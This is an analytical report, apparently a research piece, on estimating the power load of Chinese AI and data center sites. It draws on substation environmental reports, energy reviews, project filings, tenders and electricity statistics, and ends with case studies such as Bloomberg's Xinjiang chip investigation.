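The Zhonglian report leaves the site's coordinates blank, both on the form and in the site description, and omits the contact person's name and telephone number. Its cover is labelled "publicity version" (公示本), so someone probably removed these details before the bureau posted it.

Developers and consultants seem to decide for themselves what to remove, so the blanks don't show that Datong has started to hide the locations of data centers. Huoshanyun's report, posted on the same bureau's website four months earlier, gives full coordinates and even the contact's mobile number. The A4 report in Gui'an gives coordinates but masks part of the number. The redacted report still names the town and the data center base, and a base with two earlier phases should be easy to find on a satellite image, so the blanks make little practical difference. If other developers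 left the same details out for new sites in open country, outsiders would lose much more information.

The errors in the report are a bigger problem. The main table and project description list three 180 MVA transformers, but the technical specifications and the sections on noise and oil give 150 MVA, which would lower the firm load from 342 megawatts to 285. Consultants often reuse old reports, and this one contains the names of two other substations and a different district of Datong. The 150 MVA figure appears in the same parts as some of this leftover text, so 180 is more likely to be correct, but it remains provisional until another document confirms it.

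Envision's report has a similar fault. It gives the lower voltage of the transformers as 10 kilovolts in one place and as 110 and 35 kilovolts in another. Mistakes like these are a good reason to read the whole report, not just the table at the front.

Outsiders can't treat the government's approval as proof that every number in a report is right, because the reviewers don't catch everything. Two experts gave the AZ3 report 75 and 70 out of 100 and asked for corrections to the noise calculations, the size of the oil tank and the choice of substation for comparison. They were checking whether the project would harm the neighbors, so an error in transformer capacity would matter to them only if it affected the electric and magnetic fields, the noise or the oil.

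### Chips, tenants and actual load

None of the five reports gives the number or type of chips. The 238 megawatts available for computers at Huoshanyun's expansion could power about 180,000 H100s, but the halls could instead hold ordinary servers that store videos and deliver web pages. The words "AI" or "computing power" in a project's name are weak evidence of AI chips, because developers know that local governments favor such projects.

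The reports also don't identify tenants. Huawei's is the most explicit about who will use the site, stating that AZ3 is for Huawei's own use, but Huawei sells cloud computing, so the chips' users could work for any of its customers. At a site such as Zhonglian's, where the owner may rent out whole halls, the report gives no indication of who the tenants are.

The reports don't give actual load because they cover substations, which the developers treat as projects that deliver electricity and don't consume it. Huoshanyun's report states that the project uses no energy, although its transformers could supply more than 285 megawatts to the data halls next door. The environmental limits also don't depend on how full those halls are.

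Environmental reports could make a real load measurement public. Consultants often predict the effects of a new line or substation by measuring an existing one, and they sometimes record how heavily it was loaded. To predict noise, Huoshanyun's consultants used a 220-kilovolt line in another city and gave its voltage and current, which imply that it was carrying about 55 MVA. They also used the phase-two substation as a comparison for electromagnetic fields but left out its current, which would have revealed the load of a working data center at one moment in October 2025.

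The other possibility is the acceptance report, which developers have to publish after testing the fields and noise of a finished substation. The monitoring plan for Huoshanyun's expansion requires testers to record operating conditions, which for a substation normally include voltage, current and power. A new data center is unlikely to be full when its substation is tested, so the recorded power could be far below the eventual load. It would still show that the site was drawing power, which a report from before construction can't do.

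The data center's main environmental report can also help check the transformer estimate. Such reports usually list the diesel generators that take over during a power cut, because their exhaust pollutes the air. AZ3 has four platforms for these generators beside its four main data halls. If a report listed 150 generators of 2 megawatts each, the developer would be preparing for a load of up to 300 megawatts, minus the capacity of any spares.

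### Substations under a place name

All this depends on the customer building the substation. If a grid company builds it, the report will usually identify it only by a place name, as with the Hancun and Dehuang substations in Guangzhou's plan, and might describe its purpose only as meeting local demand. A search for "data center" would then miss the report, even though it was public and included the transformer capacity.

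A substation's design can help identify a data center. A public 220-kilovolt substation in China normally steps the voltage down to 110 kilovolts for other substations, and often to 35 or 10 as well for local users. The Huoshanyun and Zhonglian substations step it directly from 220 kilovolts to 10, with 72 circuits each. A substation with this design and a village name, next to a large building site, would be worth investigating. But some factories and dense city districts also need a lot of power at 10 kilovolts, so the design alone doesn't identify a data center.

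Customers' reports can help outsiders interpret the grid company's. Huoshanyun names Huquan, Shizhuang and Datong East as the stations that will supply it, and Envision names a switching station at Baiwan. An outsider who records these names can recognize them later. For example, Datong East is going through its own environmental assessment, and without Huoshanyun's report, an outsider might take it for an ordinary part of the regional grid.

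This works only when at least one customer in the area has filed a report. If a grid company built a substation for a single data center and supplied the data center entirely through 10-kilovolt cables, there might be no customer report. Authorities can also exempt a secret project from publication. An outsider would then need a document about the data center itself, such as its project filing or the government's review of its energy use.

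## Energy reviews, project filings, direct-connection lists and tenders

If a grid company owns the substation, an outsider can look for documents about the computing site itself. Energy-conservation reviews, investment filings, lists of green power direct connections and tenders can name a data center or its owner. Some also give the data center's expected electricity use, which environmental reports for substations usually leave out.

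### Energy-conservation reviews

In an energy-conservation review (节能审查), the government checks how much energy a project will use and how efficiently. New national rules from the NDRC took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies may not start building a project until it has passed the review, according to LexisNexis' *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025).

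Provinces write their own detailed versions of the energy review rules. Inner Mongolia's, *内蒙古自治区固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法*, assigns each project's review to a level of government based on the project's annual energy use in tonnes of coal equivalent. Beijing's review form, *北京市固定资产投资项目节能审查承诺书*, counts each kilowatt-hour as 0.1229 kilograms of coal equivalent, based on the heat content of electricity. At that rate, 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent is about 81 million kilowatt-hours a year, or an average load of 9.3 megawatts.

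| Annual energy use (tonnes of coal equivalent) | Who reviews the project in Inner Mongolia | Average power if it is all electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | No separate review | Under 0.9 MW |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | County | 0.9 to 4.6 MW |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | City | 4.6 to 9.3 MW |
| 10,000 or more | Regional government | 9.3 MW or more |
| 500,000 or more, in "key fields" | NDRC | About 190 MW or more |

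A site drawing a steady 100 megawatts would be far above the regional threshold, so an outsider can start with the regional government's website and skip the city and county websites. Shaanxi also sends projects to the provincial government once they reach 10,000 tonnes.

For its threshold, the NDRC converts electricity to coal either by heat content or by the amount of coal that power stations burn to generate it, about 0.3 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, and uses whichever total is higher. The NDRC also decides which industries count as key fields. If it includes data centers, it would review every site of several hundred megawatts and so have the national list that it can't get from the tariff data.

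A site drawing a steady 300 megawatts uses about 323,000 tonnes of standard coal a year if its electricity is converted by heat content, but almost 790,000 if it is converted by the coal burned to generate it. Official forms label the first figure 当量值 and the second 等价值, and an outsider who confuses them will misjudge the site's load by a factor of about 2.4.

The developer's energy report covers the site's layout, equipment, meters, annual consumption and sources of supply. The rules don't require anyone to publish it. Shaanxi's *陕西省固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法* (2025) requires the reviewing office to announce "review information" within seven working days of its decision, but doesn't specify what this has to include. Inner Mongolia requires an online system for looking up the review's process and result, but doesn't specify whether the public has access.

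Published decisions for data centers often limit PUE. In 2020, for example, Guangdong's energy bureau approved the first two buildings of a campus in Foshan, near Guangzhou, owned by the large data center company Runze. The bureau limited their PUE to 1.289 at full load. In the first five months of 2026, one building had 87 percent of its racks in use and a PUE of 1.271, while the other had 60 percent in use and a PUE of 1.337. An outsider who knows the power of the computers in a half-empty building should therefore assume a higher PUE than the decision gives.

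An annual electricity figure is more useful than an estimate from transformers because it covers the whole site and doesn't depend on how many transformers are spares. Zhongjin Data's computing base in Ulanqab is designed to use 2.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, according to China Policy, in *the AI+ energy action plan*. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of 240 megawatts. If the average is 85 percent of the peak, the peak will be about 280 megawatts.

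The design figure can still be far above actual use. Yue Hao, an engineer at a State Grid subsidiary, says data centers in the northwest reach only 30 percent of their planned load by their fifth year. At that rate, the Ulanqab base would be drawing about 72 megawatts.

Developers have some reason not to understate their expected energy use. In Inner Mongolia, officials can order changes if a site's annual energy use is more than 10 percent above the approved level. Officials also collect consumption data from running projects, but those data go into a government platform, so outsiders can't compare actual use with the approved level.

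### Late reviews, missing reviews and inspection lists

Inner Mongolia allows seven working days for the technical assessment and another 12 for the decision, with a possible extension of 10. A developer with a complete application should therefore have an answer in four to six weeks. The approval lapses if construction doesn't start within two years.

Some developers start building before they have an energy review. Runze received a construction permit for its third building in Foshan, A-3, in March 2021 and built the shell without a review. The provincial energy bureau gave its approval in April 2026, when Runze expected to open the building later that year. An outsider relying on energy reviews would have learned of A-3 five years after the construction permit.

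A data center can operate without an energy review. Yixin Technology, a data center company, sold the subsidiary that owned a computing center in Guangzhou's Nansha district because the center had failed to obtain its review. The buyer was a company controlled by Zhang Limin, who also controls Yixin and continued to run the center. 西部证券 (2026), the financial adviser to a textile company that wanted to buy Yixin, disclosed the sale in answers to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange. Stock-exchange documents are worth searching for such cases because regulators ask listed companies about missing approvals.

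Projects that involve state secrets don't need a separate energy review. In Inner Mongolia, they are also exempt from the short energy declaration that small projects submit.

Officials also publish lists of the projects and companies they inspect. The Beijing Municipal Development and Reform Commission (北京市发展和改革委员会) posted a list of its energy-review checks for the last quarter of 2025 that includes the second phase of a Zhonglian computing park in Fangshan district. The list gives the owner, the inspection date and the result, but no power figures.

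Shanghai's 2026 list of organizations subject to energy-conservation inspection (上海市经济信息化委, *上海市2026年度重点行业领域节能监察单位名单*) includes data centers as well as steelworks and refineries. It gives both the legal owner and the name people in the industry would recognize. For example, it lists a company called Longrui (珑睿) as the owner of Tencent's AI computing center for the Yangtze Delta. An outsider who had found only the name "Longrui" in a substation report could use the list to connect it to Tencent.

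### Investment filings and project codes

A company that builds a data center with its own money normally only has to file the project (备案) with the local government before construction. The State Council's regulations on company investment, in force since 2017, require the company to give its own details and the project's name, location, scale, contents and total investment. Officials check that the information is complete and that the project isn't a prohibited type. They don't judge whether the project is a good investment or whether the grid can supply it with power.

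Developers file projects through a national online platform, which gives each one a code. In the code for Runze's Foshan campus, 2020-440608-65-03-030009, 2020 is the year, 440608 is the official number for Foshan's Gaoming district, and 65 is the national classification number for software and information technology services. Newer codes have a different layout but still identify the place.

The platform's public pages generally show the project's name and code, the office that handled it, and the result and date of each approval. Some provincial versions add the size of the buildings and a description of the work. A developer may mention racks or computing speed in the description, but the regulations don't require developers to state the site's electrical load.

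The project code is most useful for linking documents. In Shaanxi, the official request for an energy review must include it, and the project details must match those in the filing and on the platform. Envision's environmental report for Ulanqab also includes a code. An outsider who finds a code in one document can search for it in others, even if the developer calls the site a "big data base" in one and an "intelligent computing center" in another.

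However, codes don't always match the physical site. Runze filed A-3 in 2020 as part of the first phase of the Foshan campus, but the energy bureau reviewed it in 2026 as part of the second phase, together with two new buildings. Someone who added up the buildings under each phase could count A-3 twice.

Filings are also weak evidence of size. The trade site Seetao's *In 2026, the total investment in eleven major projects exceeded 4 billion* (2026) reports eleven newly filed data center and computing projects worth about 4.06 billion yuan in total. That would pay for about 200 megawatts at the average cost per megawatt of Ulanqab's approved projects, but only 16 megawatts at that of the VNET campus, whose figure includes the chips.

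A filing also does not show how quickly the developer will build. Yixin started building a computing center in Zixing, Hunan, in August 2022. By June 2025 it had spent about 77 million yuan of an expected 177 million. An outsider needs later evidence, such as a construction permit or a satellite image, to tell a slow project from one about to open.

### Green power direct connections

The NDRC and NEA started the national scheme for green power direct connection in 2025 with a notice covering projects with a single electricity user. In May 2026, they issued a second notice extending the scheme to several users sharing one supply. Shanghai's plan of July 2026, *上海市绿电直连有序发展工作方案*, cites both notices as its basis.

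By April 2026, the authorities had approved 99 projects with 34.05 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai accelerates development of green power direct connection* (2026). One person could check all 99 in a week or two if the provinces publish their lists.

Many users of direct connections won't be data centers. The government also supports these connections for energy-intensive industries and for exporters that must prove their electricity is green, Che and Baptista reported for Reuters in June 2026. Xinjiang approved its first four projects in April 2026, with a total of 630 megawatts of wind and solar. They supply industries including polysilicon and coal chemicals, according to Seetao's *The first batch of green power projects in Xinjiang has been approved* (2026).

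Shanghai has a named computing user with a published size, but it is very small. The underwater data center in the Lin-gang area, which takes power directly from a wind farm, has a planned capacity of 24 megawatts, with 2.3 megawatts in its first phase.

For larger sites, the wind and solar capacity is often easier to find than the load, but it is only a rough guide to the load. The dedicated wind, solar and storage station at Zhongjin's Ulanqab base has a capacity of 300 megawatts and supplies an average of 96 megawatts, about 40 percent of the base's designed consumption. The average approved project has 344 megawatts of wind and solar, which would produce an average of about 110 megawatts at the same ratio of output to capacity. The user's average load would be about 110 megawatts if the project met all of its needs, but about 370 megawatts if it met only 30 percent, the minimum in the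 2025 notice for projects connected to the public grid.

Zhongjin gets the rest of its electricity from additional green power bought on the market and, as a last resort, from the public grid. Together these sources have to supply an average of 144 megawatts, and on a calm night they may have to supply nearly the whole load once the batteries run down. In Zhongwei, a 500-megawatt solar station began supplying the city's data center base directly in May 2026, 环球网 reports, but it produces no power at night.

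A site with a direct connection therefore normally still needs a grid connection large enough for most of its load, and that connection produces the same documents as any other. Off-grid projects are the exception. Inner Mongolia's energy bureau says in a January 2026 explanation of its rules that these projects must be able to run entirely on their own, with no electrical link to the public grid. Such a site would have no supply offer or grid meter, but its wind farms, solar panels and batteries would be easy to see on satellite images.

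According to the bureau's explanation, a new load qualifies for a direct connection only after the responsible office has approved or filed the project. An investment filing should therefore already exist when an outsider finds the direct connection.

Future direct-connection lists could be less informative if companies share lines. A computing park that supplies ten companies over one line may be listed under its operator's name, with one figure for total capacity. However, a national action plan from May 2026 calls for pilots that match AI computing facilities of around a gigawatt with their own energy systems. If the government publishes those projects by name, they will be among the easiest large computing loads to find.

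### Tenders by grid companies, data centers and contractors

China's tendering law requires open competition for many projects that use state money. Under rules from 2018, the usual threshold is 4 million yuan for construction work and 2 million for equipment, less than the price of one large 220-kilovolt transformer. The grid companies and the three big telecom operators are state-owned, so they publish tenders regularly. A private developer using its own money can ask a few suppliers for prices instead.

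State Grid buys transformers for many projects at once through its own procurement website. The lists attached to its tenders usually include each substation's name, the voltage and capacity of the equipment, and a delivery date. China Southern Power Grid, which supplies Guangzhou, runs its own tenders. Similar lists there could provide the capacity of the substations for data centers, which the city's plan lists only by name. Grid companies' tenders usually don't identify the customer a substation is for, so an outsider must already know the substation's name.

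A tender from a data center's owner can be more direct. If a telecom operator sought transformers for a named site, an outsider could estimate the site's load from the tender, just as from an environmental report. Tenders for cooling equipment and diesel generators can provide a second estimate. State-owned construction companies also publish notices seeking subcontractors, and these may name a private developer's site that the developer has never advertised.

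Server tenders show what the site is for, which documents about transformers can't do. But the size of an order can be a poor guide to the size of the site. A 300-megawatt site with a PUE of 1.2 could hold about 24,500 eight-chip H100 servers at their maximum power, so an order for 1,000 would account for only about 12 megawatts. A telecom operator may also divide a large order among many cities.

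Companies that rent data centers sometimes use tenders too. One of China's leading internet and cloud companies chose Runze's A-3 through a tender, and Runze expects to lease the entire building to that company. An outsider could have learned from the award who would use the computers, but private companies don't have to publish such awards, and Runze calls the tenant only "Customer A" in its disclosures to investors.

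Spending on A-3 also shows that a construction tender may come years before a building draws much power, while a tender for equipment in a finished building is a sign that it will open soon. Runze budgeted about 294 million yuan for the main structure, 338 million for fitting out the building and 362 million for equipment. At the end of 2025, the structure was 98 percent complete, but Runze had spent less than 0.1 percent of the equipment budget. By the end of May 2026, it had spent 29 percent.

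Tenders can be easy to miss. The law allows a buyer to offer the tender documents for as little as five days, although bidders for compulsory tenders must have at least 20 days to prepare. The buyer then posts the leading candidates for at least three days. The official platforms must keep their notices traceable for at least ten years, but the attachments may not stay readable online for that long. Often only registered bidders can open the technical specifications from the start, so a saved notice may describe a "power supply project" without giving its capacity.

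Commercial databases copy many of these notices, but foreign users may have trouble getting access. Reporters investigating data centers in Xinjiang sensibly combined tenders with investment approvals, since the approval identifies the project and the tenders show whether anyone is building it.

### How early each document appears

The second phase of Runze's campus shows the normal order better than A-3 does. Its new building, B-1, has a planned power of 112.5 megawatts, enough to count as a large computing load by itself. Runze filed the second phase on 10 February 2026, and the energy bureau approved its energy report in mid-April. After the approval, Runze was still working on the grid connection plan and construction permit. It planned to start construction in the third quarter and open B-1 in 2028.

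| Document | When it usually appears | What it shows about power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment filing | First, before construction | Usually only investment, buildings or racks | Many projects change or stall |
| Energy-conservation review | Before construction, about two months after the filing for B-1 | Annual energy use or PUE, if the office publishes them | Some developers build before the review |
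| Direct-connection list | After the filing, with no fixed date | Wind and solar capacity, sometimes the user's load | Most sites have no direct connection |
| Tender | From design to the installation of servers | Transformer capacity or equipment ratings | Private developers need not publish |

An outsider who found the decision on B-1's energy report in April 2026 would have had at least a year and a half of warning, compared with less than a year for some customer substations in Datong and Gui'an. The energy review is the only one of these documents that must cover the whole site's annual consumption. If the reviewing office publishes that figure, it is a better starting point than an investment sum or a rack count. If the office publishes only the project's name, the outsider can use the project code to look for an environmental report that gives the transformer capacity.

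## Electricity statistics and the smallest load they can show

Reviews, filings and tenders describe a site that a developer intends to build. Once the site is running, the grid company's meters record how much electricity it uses. Each customer's readings are not public, but officials and grid companies publish totals for whole industries and areas. An outsider can use these totals to look for a site large enough to show up in them.

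### The national figures

The NEA publishes national electricity use by industry every month, including a category called "internet data services" that covers many data centers. The latest figures, released on 23 November, are in 国家能源局's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026). Internet data services used 9.9 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in October, 34.7 percent more than a year earlier, and 89.2 terawatt-hours in the first ten months, up 40.8 percent. Growth has slowed since the first half of the year, when it was 44 percent, according to China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026).

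Commenting on the same data, Wu Liqiang, an analyst at the China Electricity Council, the power industry's association, attributed 18.9 percent of October's growth in national electricity use to internet data services (周, 2026, *10月居民生活用电量同比下降6.4%*).

A second, broader figure covers all "computing centers". The NEA announced at a conference in May 2026 that they used 170 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to 廖's *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时* (2026). That is 1.6 percent of the national total of 10,368 terawatt-hours given in 中国信息报's *2025年全社会用电量首超10万亿千瓦时* (2026). The NEA also counted 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips, so some part of the government must keep a list of large clusters, even if nobody has a list of large connection applications.

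Electricity use in the eight East Data West Computing hubs grew by an average of about 39.5 percent a year over three years. 环球网 gives separate rates for two of them, 33.3 percent for Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei and 66.5 percent for Inner Mongolia, but no terawatt-hours for either. At 66.5 percent a year, Inner Mongolia's use more than quadrupled in three years, but an outsider can't tell from what level.

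### A 300-megawatt site in the totals

A new 300-megawatt site drawing 80 percent of its full load on average, or 240 megawatts, would use 2.1 terawatt-hours a year. That is about 1.2 percent of what all of China's computing centers used in 2025. The NEA expects computing to add more than 100 terawatt-hours a year until 2030, and it repeated this forecast in October (孙 and 杨, 2026, *“十五五”全国算力用电量预计年均新增1000亿千瓦时以上*). At that pace, ordinary growth takes about eight days to add as much to annual consumption as the new site would. If the NEA rounded the 2025 total to the nearest 10 terawatt-hours, the rounding error could be as large as the annual consumption of two such sites.

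The monthly figure isn't much better for detecting the site. The site would use 0.18 terawatt-hours in October, and the NEA gives consumption only to the nearest 0.1 terawatt-hours. The site would raise the growth rate for internet data services by about 2.4 percentage points, which is small compared with the nine-point fall in that rate between the first half of the year and October.

The same site would be easy to see in a single city's statistics. 环球网 reported that Shenzhen's data centers used 273 gigawatt-hours (million kilowatt-hours) from 1 to 27 May 2026, 20 percent more than a year earlier. The site would use about 156 gigawatt-hours over the same period, equal to 57 percent of the total for the city's data centers. If it had opened in Shenzhen, their growth would have been nearly 90 percent instead of 20 percent.

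A district's growth rate can help rule out a large new load even without the district's total. Data center electricity use in Shenzhen's Guangming district rose by 85 percent over the same days. Across the whole city, data centers used about 46 gigawatt-hours more than a year earlier, an average increase of 70 megawatts. Unless use fell elsewhere in the city, Guangming's increase was no larger than that, which is too small for a new 300-megawatt site running at 80 percent.

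China Southern Power Grid publishes totals for larger areas. Its 398 data center customers bought 15.7 terawatt-hours in the first ten months of 2026, up 25.6 percent, according to 林 (2026), in *南方电网398家数据中心电量同比增长超两成*. In Guangdong alone, 309 data centers used 5.97 terawatt-hours in the first half, up 21 percent, according to 钛媒体's *上半年广东省309家数据中心总用电量同比大增21.15%* (2026). They drew an average of 4.5 megawatts each. A site drawing 240 megawatts would match more than 50 of them, and its consumption over half a year would about equal the year-on-year increase from all the province's data centers combined.

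The Gui'an hub zone in Guizhou is small enough for a precise check. Its data centers used 3.37 terawatt-hours in the first ten months, up 41 percent, according to 央视网's *从前10个月全社会用电量“增”透视中国经济向稳向新行 数字经济正成为新引擎* (2026). That is an average load of about 460 megawatts.

The table applies the same calculation to all these figures. The base is the average load in the same period of 2025, except in the first row, which uses the average for all of 2025. The last column gives the size of a site, also running at 80 percent, that would add 10 percentage points to growth.

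| Published figure | Base | Growth added by a 300 MW site | Site that adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing centers, all China | 19,400 MW | 1.2 points | 2,400 MW |
| Internet data services, all China | 8,700 MW | 2.8 points | 1,100 MW |
| Data centers, China Southern Power Grid | 1,710 MW | 14 points | 210 MW |
| Data centers, Guangdong | 1,140 MW | 21 points | 140 MW |
| Data centers, Shenzhen | 350 MW | 68 points | 44 MW |
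| Data centers, Gui'an | 330 MW | 74 points | 41 MW |

The 10-point threshold is a judgement. It suits the national figures, where growth can change by nearly that much within a year. It is probably too high for Shenzhen, where data center growth stayed between 20 and 22 percent in three announcements in 2026, so a jump of five points would deserve attention.

The thresholds will also rise as the totals grow. If Gui'an's electricity consumption keeps growing at 41 percent a year, it will double in two years, and a site will then have to be twice as large to stand out.

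### Which areas publish figures

City figures are the most useful, but few cities seem to publish them regularly. The best case is Shenzhen, whose grid bureau reports every quarter. Its figures for the first half came out on 8 July (孔, 2026, *深圳2026年上半年全社会用电量同比增长7.69%*), and the next set followed on 8 October. But Shenzhen isn't in any of the ten hub zones, and land there is expensive, so it is an unlikely place for a new site of several hundred megawatts.

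Besides Gui'an, at least two hub zones had a figure for electricity consumption or load in 2026. Zhongwei reported its load for May, and the Ulanqab part of the Horinger zone reported its consumption for the first half of the year. None of the three figures is clearly part of a regular series, so an outsider tracking a zone might wait a year for the next figure or find that it covers a different set of customers.

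The statistics give only a growth rate for a fourth zone, Shaoguan in Guangdong. Its data centers used 409 percent more electricity in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, the fastest growth of the province's 21 cities. The provincial and Shenzhen totals limit how large this increase can be. Guangdong's data centers used about 1.04 terawatt-hours more than a year earlier, and Shenzhen's accounted for 0.3 terawatt-hours of that. If use didn't fall in the other cities, Shaoguan's increase was at most 0.75 terawatt-hours, an average of about 170 megawatts. In that case, all of Shaoguan's data centers together averaged no more than about 215 megawatts. The increase could have come from one large site filling up or from several smaller ones.

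Seven of the ten hub zones are in State Grid's territory, where the figures are less complete. 央视网 reported that internet data services in Jiangsu used 23 percent more electricity in October than a year earlier, but it gave no total. Data centers account for more than 10 percent of all electricity use in northern Hebei, which includes the Zhangjiakou zone, according to State Grid researcher Wang Zesen in Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026). That share describes a single point in time, and it would have to rise noticeably before an outsider could infer a new site.

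The grid company in northern Hebei can see much more than electricity statistics show. During an evening peak in August, 11 computing centers there freed up more than 100 megawatts within about ten minutes. Coordinating that must have required someone to monitor each site's load almost in real time.

Figures for areas smaller than a city usually appear because a company or local government wants to advertise rapid growth. In an announcement about AI and related industries, for example, China Southern Power Grid reported that electricity sales in one Shantou development zone had risen by 1,197.7 percent. It didn't give the starting level, which may have been tiny. Such announcements can help an outsider choose a district to check on satellite images, but a county that publishes nothing may still have a large new site.

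### How grid companies classify data centers

The two national figures differ by far more electricity than one site uses. The growth rate implies that internet data services used about 63 terawatt-hours in the first ten months of 2025, so the total for the year was probably just under 80. That is less than half of the 170 terawatt-hours for computing centers. Most of the difference must be counted in other industries' totals.

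Chinese statistics classify electricity use by the customer's industry, and a data center can belong to several. Internet data services are a branch of "internet and related services", but the project code for Runze's campus in Foshan puts it under software and information technology, so its electricity may be counted there. A telecom operator's data center could count as telecommunications and a bank's as finance.

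Wang, Han and Wei describe the same problem in *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* (2025). Official statistics often put data centers into broad commercial or communications categories, and small ones inside office buildings may share a meter with other users. China's centralized grid would make a standard register easier to set up, but the country has few working examples. Grid companies often get involved only when a project needs a connection, and rely on the demand the developer declares.

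Shared meters shouldn't be a problem at a 300-megawatt site with its own substation. The category its electricity is recorded under matters more. In Shenzhen, data centers used 21 percent more electricity in the first half of 2026, while use in the "internet data services" category grew by 71 percent. By the end of September the rates were 21.5 and 57.5 percent, according to 蒋 (2026), in *用电量增长6.4%，对一个工业城市意味着什么？*. The two measures clearly cover different customers. The category may have grown faster because of a few new sites, or because the grid bureau moved existing customers into it. An outsider should therefore prefer a figure for a stated number of data centers, such as Guangdong's 309, and check whether that number changed.

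If a grid company labelled a new site as a factory, the site would be missing from both measures and would appear only in the city's total electricity use. In Shenzhen, a 300-megawatt site would add less than two percentage points to the growth rate of that total. The rate fell by 1.3 points between the first half and the first nine months, so the site could easily go unnoticed.

The two available annual totals for computing centers probably cover different sites or use different methods. The NEA's total for 2025, 170 terawatt-hours, is only 13 percent above the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's rack-based figure of 150 terawatt-hours for 2023, yet electricity use in the hubs was supposedly growing by almost 40 percent a year. If the totals were comparable, the hubs would have used very little of the electricity in 2023, which is implausible for regions that include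 Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong.

International estimates add to the doubt. The International Energy Agency (IEA) put China's share of the world's data center electricity at 25 percent in 2024, according to *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Ye, 2025). 人民网 (2025) gives the IEA's world total as 415 terawatt-hours, so China's share would be about 104 terawatt-hours. That is 46 terawatt-hours below the Chinese estimate for 2023, or about the annual use of 22 sites like the one in the example.

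### Slow filling and late figures

The calculation assumes that the site runs at 80 percent from the first day, but many data centers fill far more slowly. Yue Hao put data centers in the northwest at 30 percent of planned load by the fifth year. A 300-megawatt site that filled evenly at that rate would add 18 megawatts a year. Even in Shenzhen, that would raise annual growth by only about five percentage points, and an outsider could mistake it for a few ordinary server halls. A company that already has its chips would probably fill its site within months, so a new AI training cluster should produce a sharper rise than a data center built to rent out.

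Cumulative figures also make it harder to see when a large load starts. If the site had opened in Gui'an on 1 October and run at 80 percent, it would have added only about 7 points to growth for January to October, not 74. An outsider can partly correct for this by subtracting one cumulative total from the next. For internet data services, this gives 39.8 terawatt-hours for July to October. But the method requires totals, and many local reports give only percentages.

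The delay before publication varies from a few days to more than a year. China Southern Power Grid released its figures for January to October on 6 November, and the NEA took about three weeks. The national total for computing centers in 2025 came out in late May 2026. City yearbooks are slower. The 2024 yearbook from 广州市统计局, Guangzhou's statistics bureau, goes up to 2023 and groups many services into broad categories. A 300-megawatt site would still be large compared with these categories, since Guangzhou's whole construction industry used 1.8 terawatt-hours in 2023.

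Even the fastest of these figures comes out after a site has started to draw power, while an energy review can come well over a year before a site opens. Statistics are therefore better for checking a known site than for discovering one. In Gui'an, for example, the first transformers at Huawei's two sites could reliably supply 380 megawatts, more than four-fifths of the average load of all the zone's data centers in 2026. Several other companies also have data centers there, so Huawei's two sites were probably not both open and full. If the zone's average load later rose by 150 megawatts or more within a few months, an outsider would have good reason to check whether one of Huawei's sites had started up.

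## Computing sites that outsiders have found

Outsiders have located several large Chinese computing sites, mostly without using grid records. Bloomberg News reporters read investment approvals and tenders. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, measures sites from satellite images, and the analysis firm SemiAnalysis has sent people to one site. Their work gives some idea of how early an outsider can learn about a site and how wrong the estimates can be.

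### Bloomberg's investigation in Xinjiang

In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in data centers in Xinjiang and Qinghai. Its reporters had pieced the plans together from investment approvals, tender documents and company filings. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that about 70 percent of the chips, roughly 80,500, were for one state-owned compound in Yiwu, a desert county in Xinjiang. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* dates some of the approvals to the last quarter of 2024, at least six months before Bloomberg's report.

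The companies had told the authorities they intended to use H100s and H200s. Their openness is surprising, because the United States required Nvidia to have a license to sell either chip to China and had granted none.

The table converts the chips into power, at 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip server and a PUE of 1.2.

| Project | Chips | Servers alone | Whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 39 projects | 115,000 | 147 MW | 176 MW |
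| Yiwu compound | 80,500 | 103 MW | 123 MW |
| Nyocor, one of the larger other projects | 5,000 | 6.4 MW | 7.7 MW |
| Average of the 38 projects other than Yiwu | about 900 | 1.2 MW | 1.4 MW |

Yiwu would only just count as a large computing load. Most of the other projects could connect at 10 kilovolts, without a customer substation or its environmental report. Bloomberg's documents revealed projects that an outsider searching power plans and substation reports would almost certainly have missed.

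The reporters also went to Yiwu, where they found construction under way and a large solar power tower in the county. They asked eight data center operators there for interviews, but the operators ignored them, refused, or agreed and then canceled at short notice, according to passages of the article reproduced in skybrian-links' *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips*. The reporters could confirm the construction from outside, but not which chips would be installed.

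TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China* reports that Bloomberg also spoke to more than a dozen people involved in US investigations or familiar with them, and none said they had known about the data centers in Xinjiang. If they hadn't known, reporters using public documents had found something new to people with access to government investigations. But those people may have been concentrating on smuggled chips, and other parts of the US government might have known.

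They believed that China had some banned chips, but doubted that any smuggling network could deliver more than 100,000 to one place. Two senior officials from the Biden administration estimated that the whole country had around 25,000 banned chips, less than a quarter of what the projects needed. Nvidia said that building a data center from unofficial or used parts was risky and impractical, and that the company provided no support for restricted products in China. Bloomberg found no evidence that the companies had obtained the chips or could obtain them.

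The plans were also ambitious by local standards. The Chinese government had said that one finished center in Xinjiang provided 24,000 petaFLOPS, which Tom's Hardware equates with about 12,000 H100s. That center would draw only about 18 megawatts, and the Yiwu compound would have drawn almost seven times as much. Local officials were offering investors a 20 percent discount on electricity, which gave developers a reason to promise impressive hardware.

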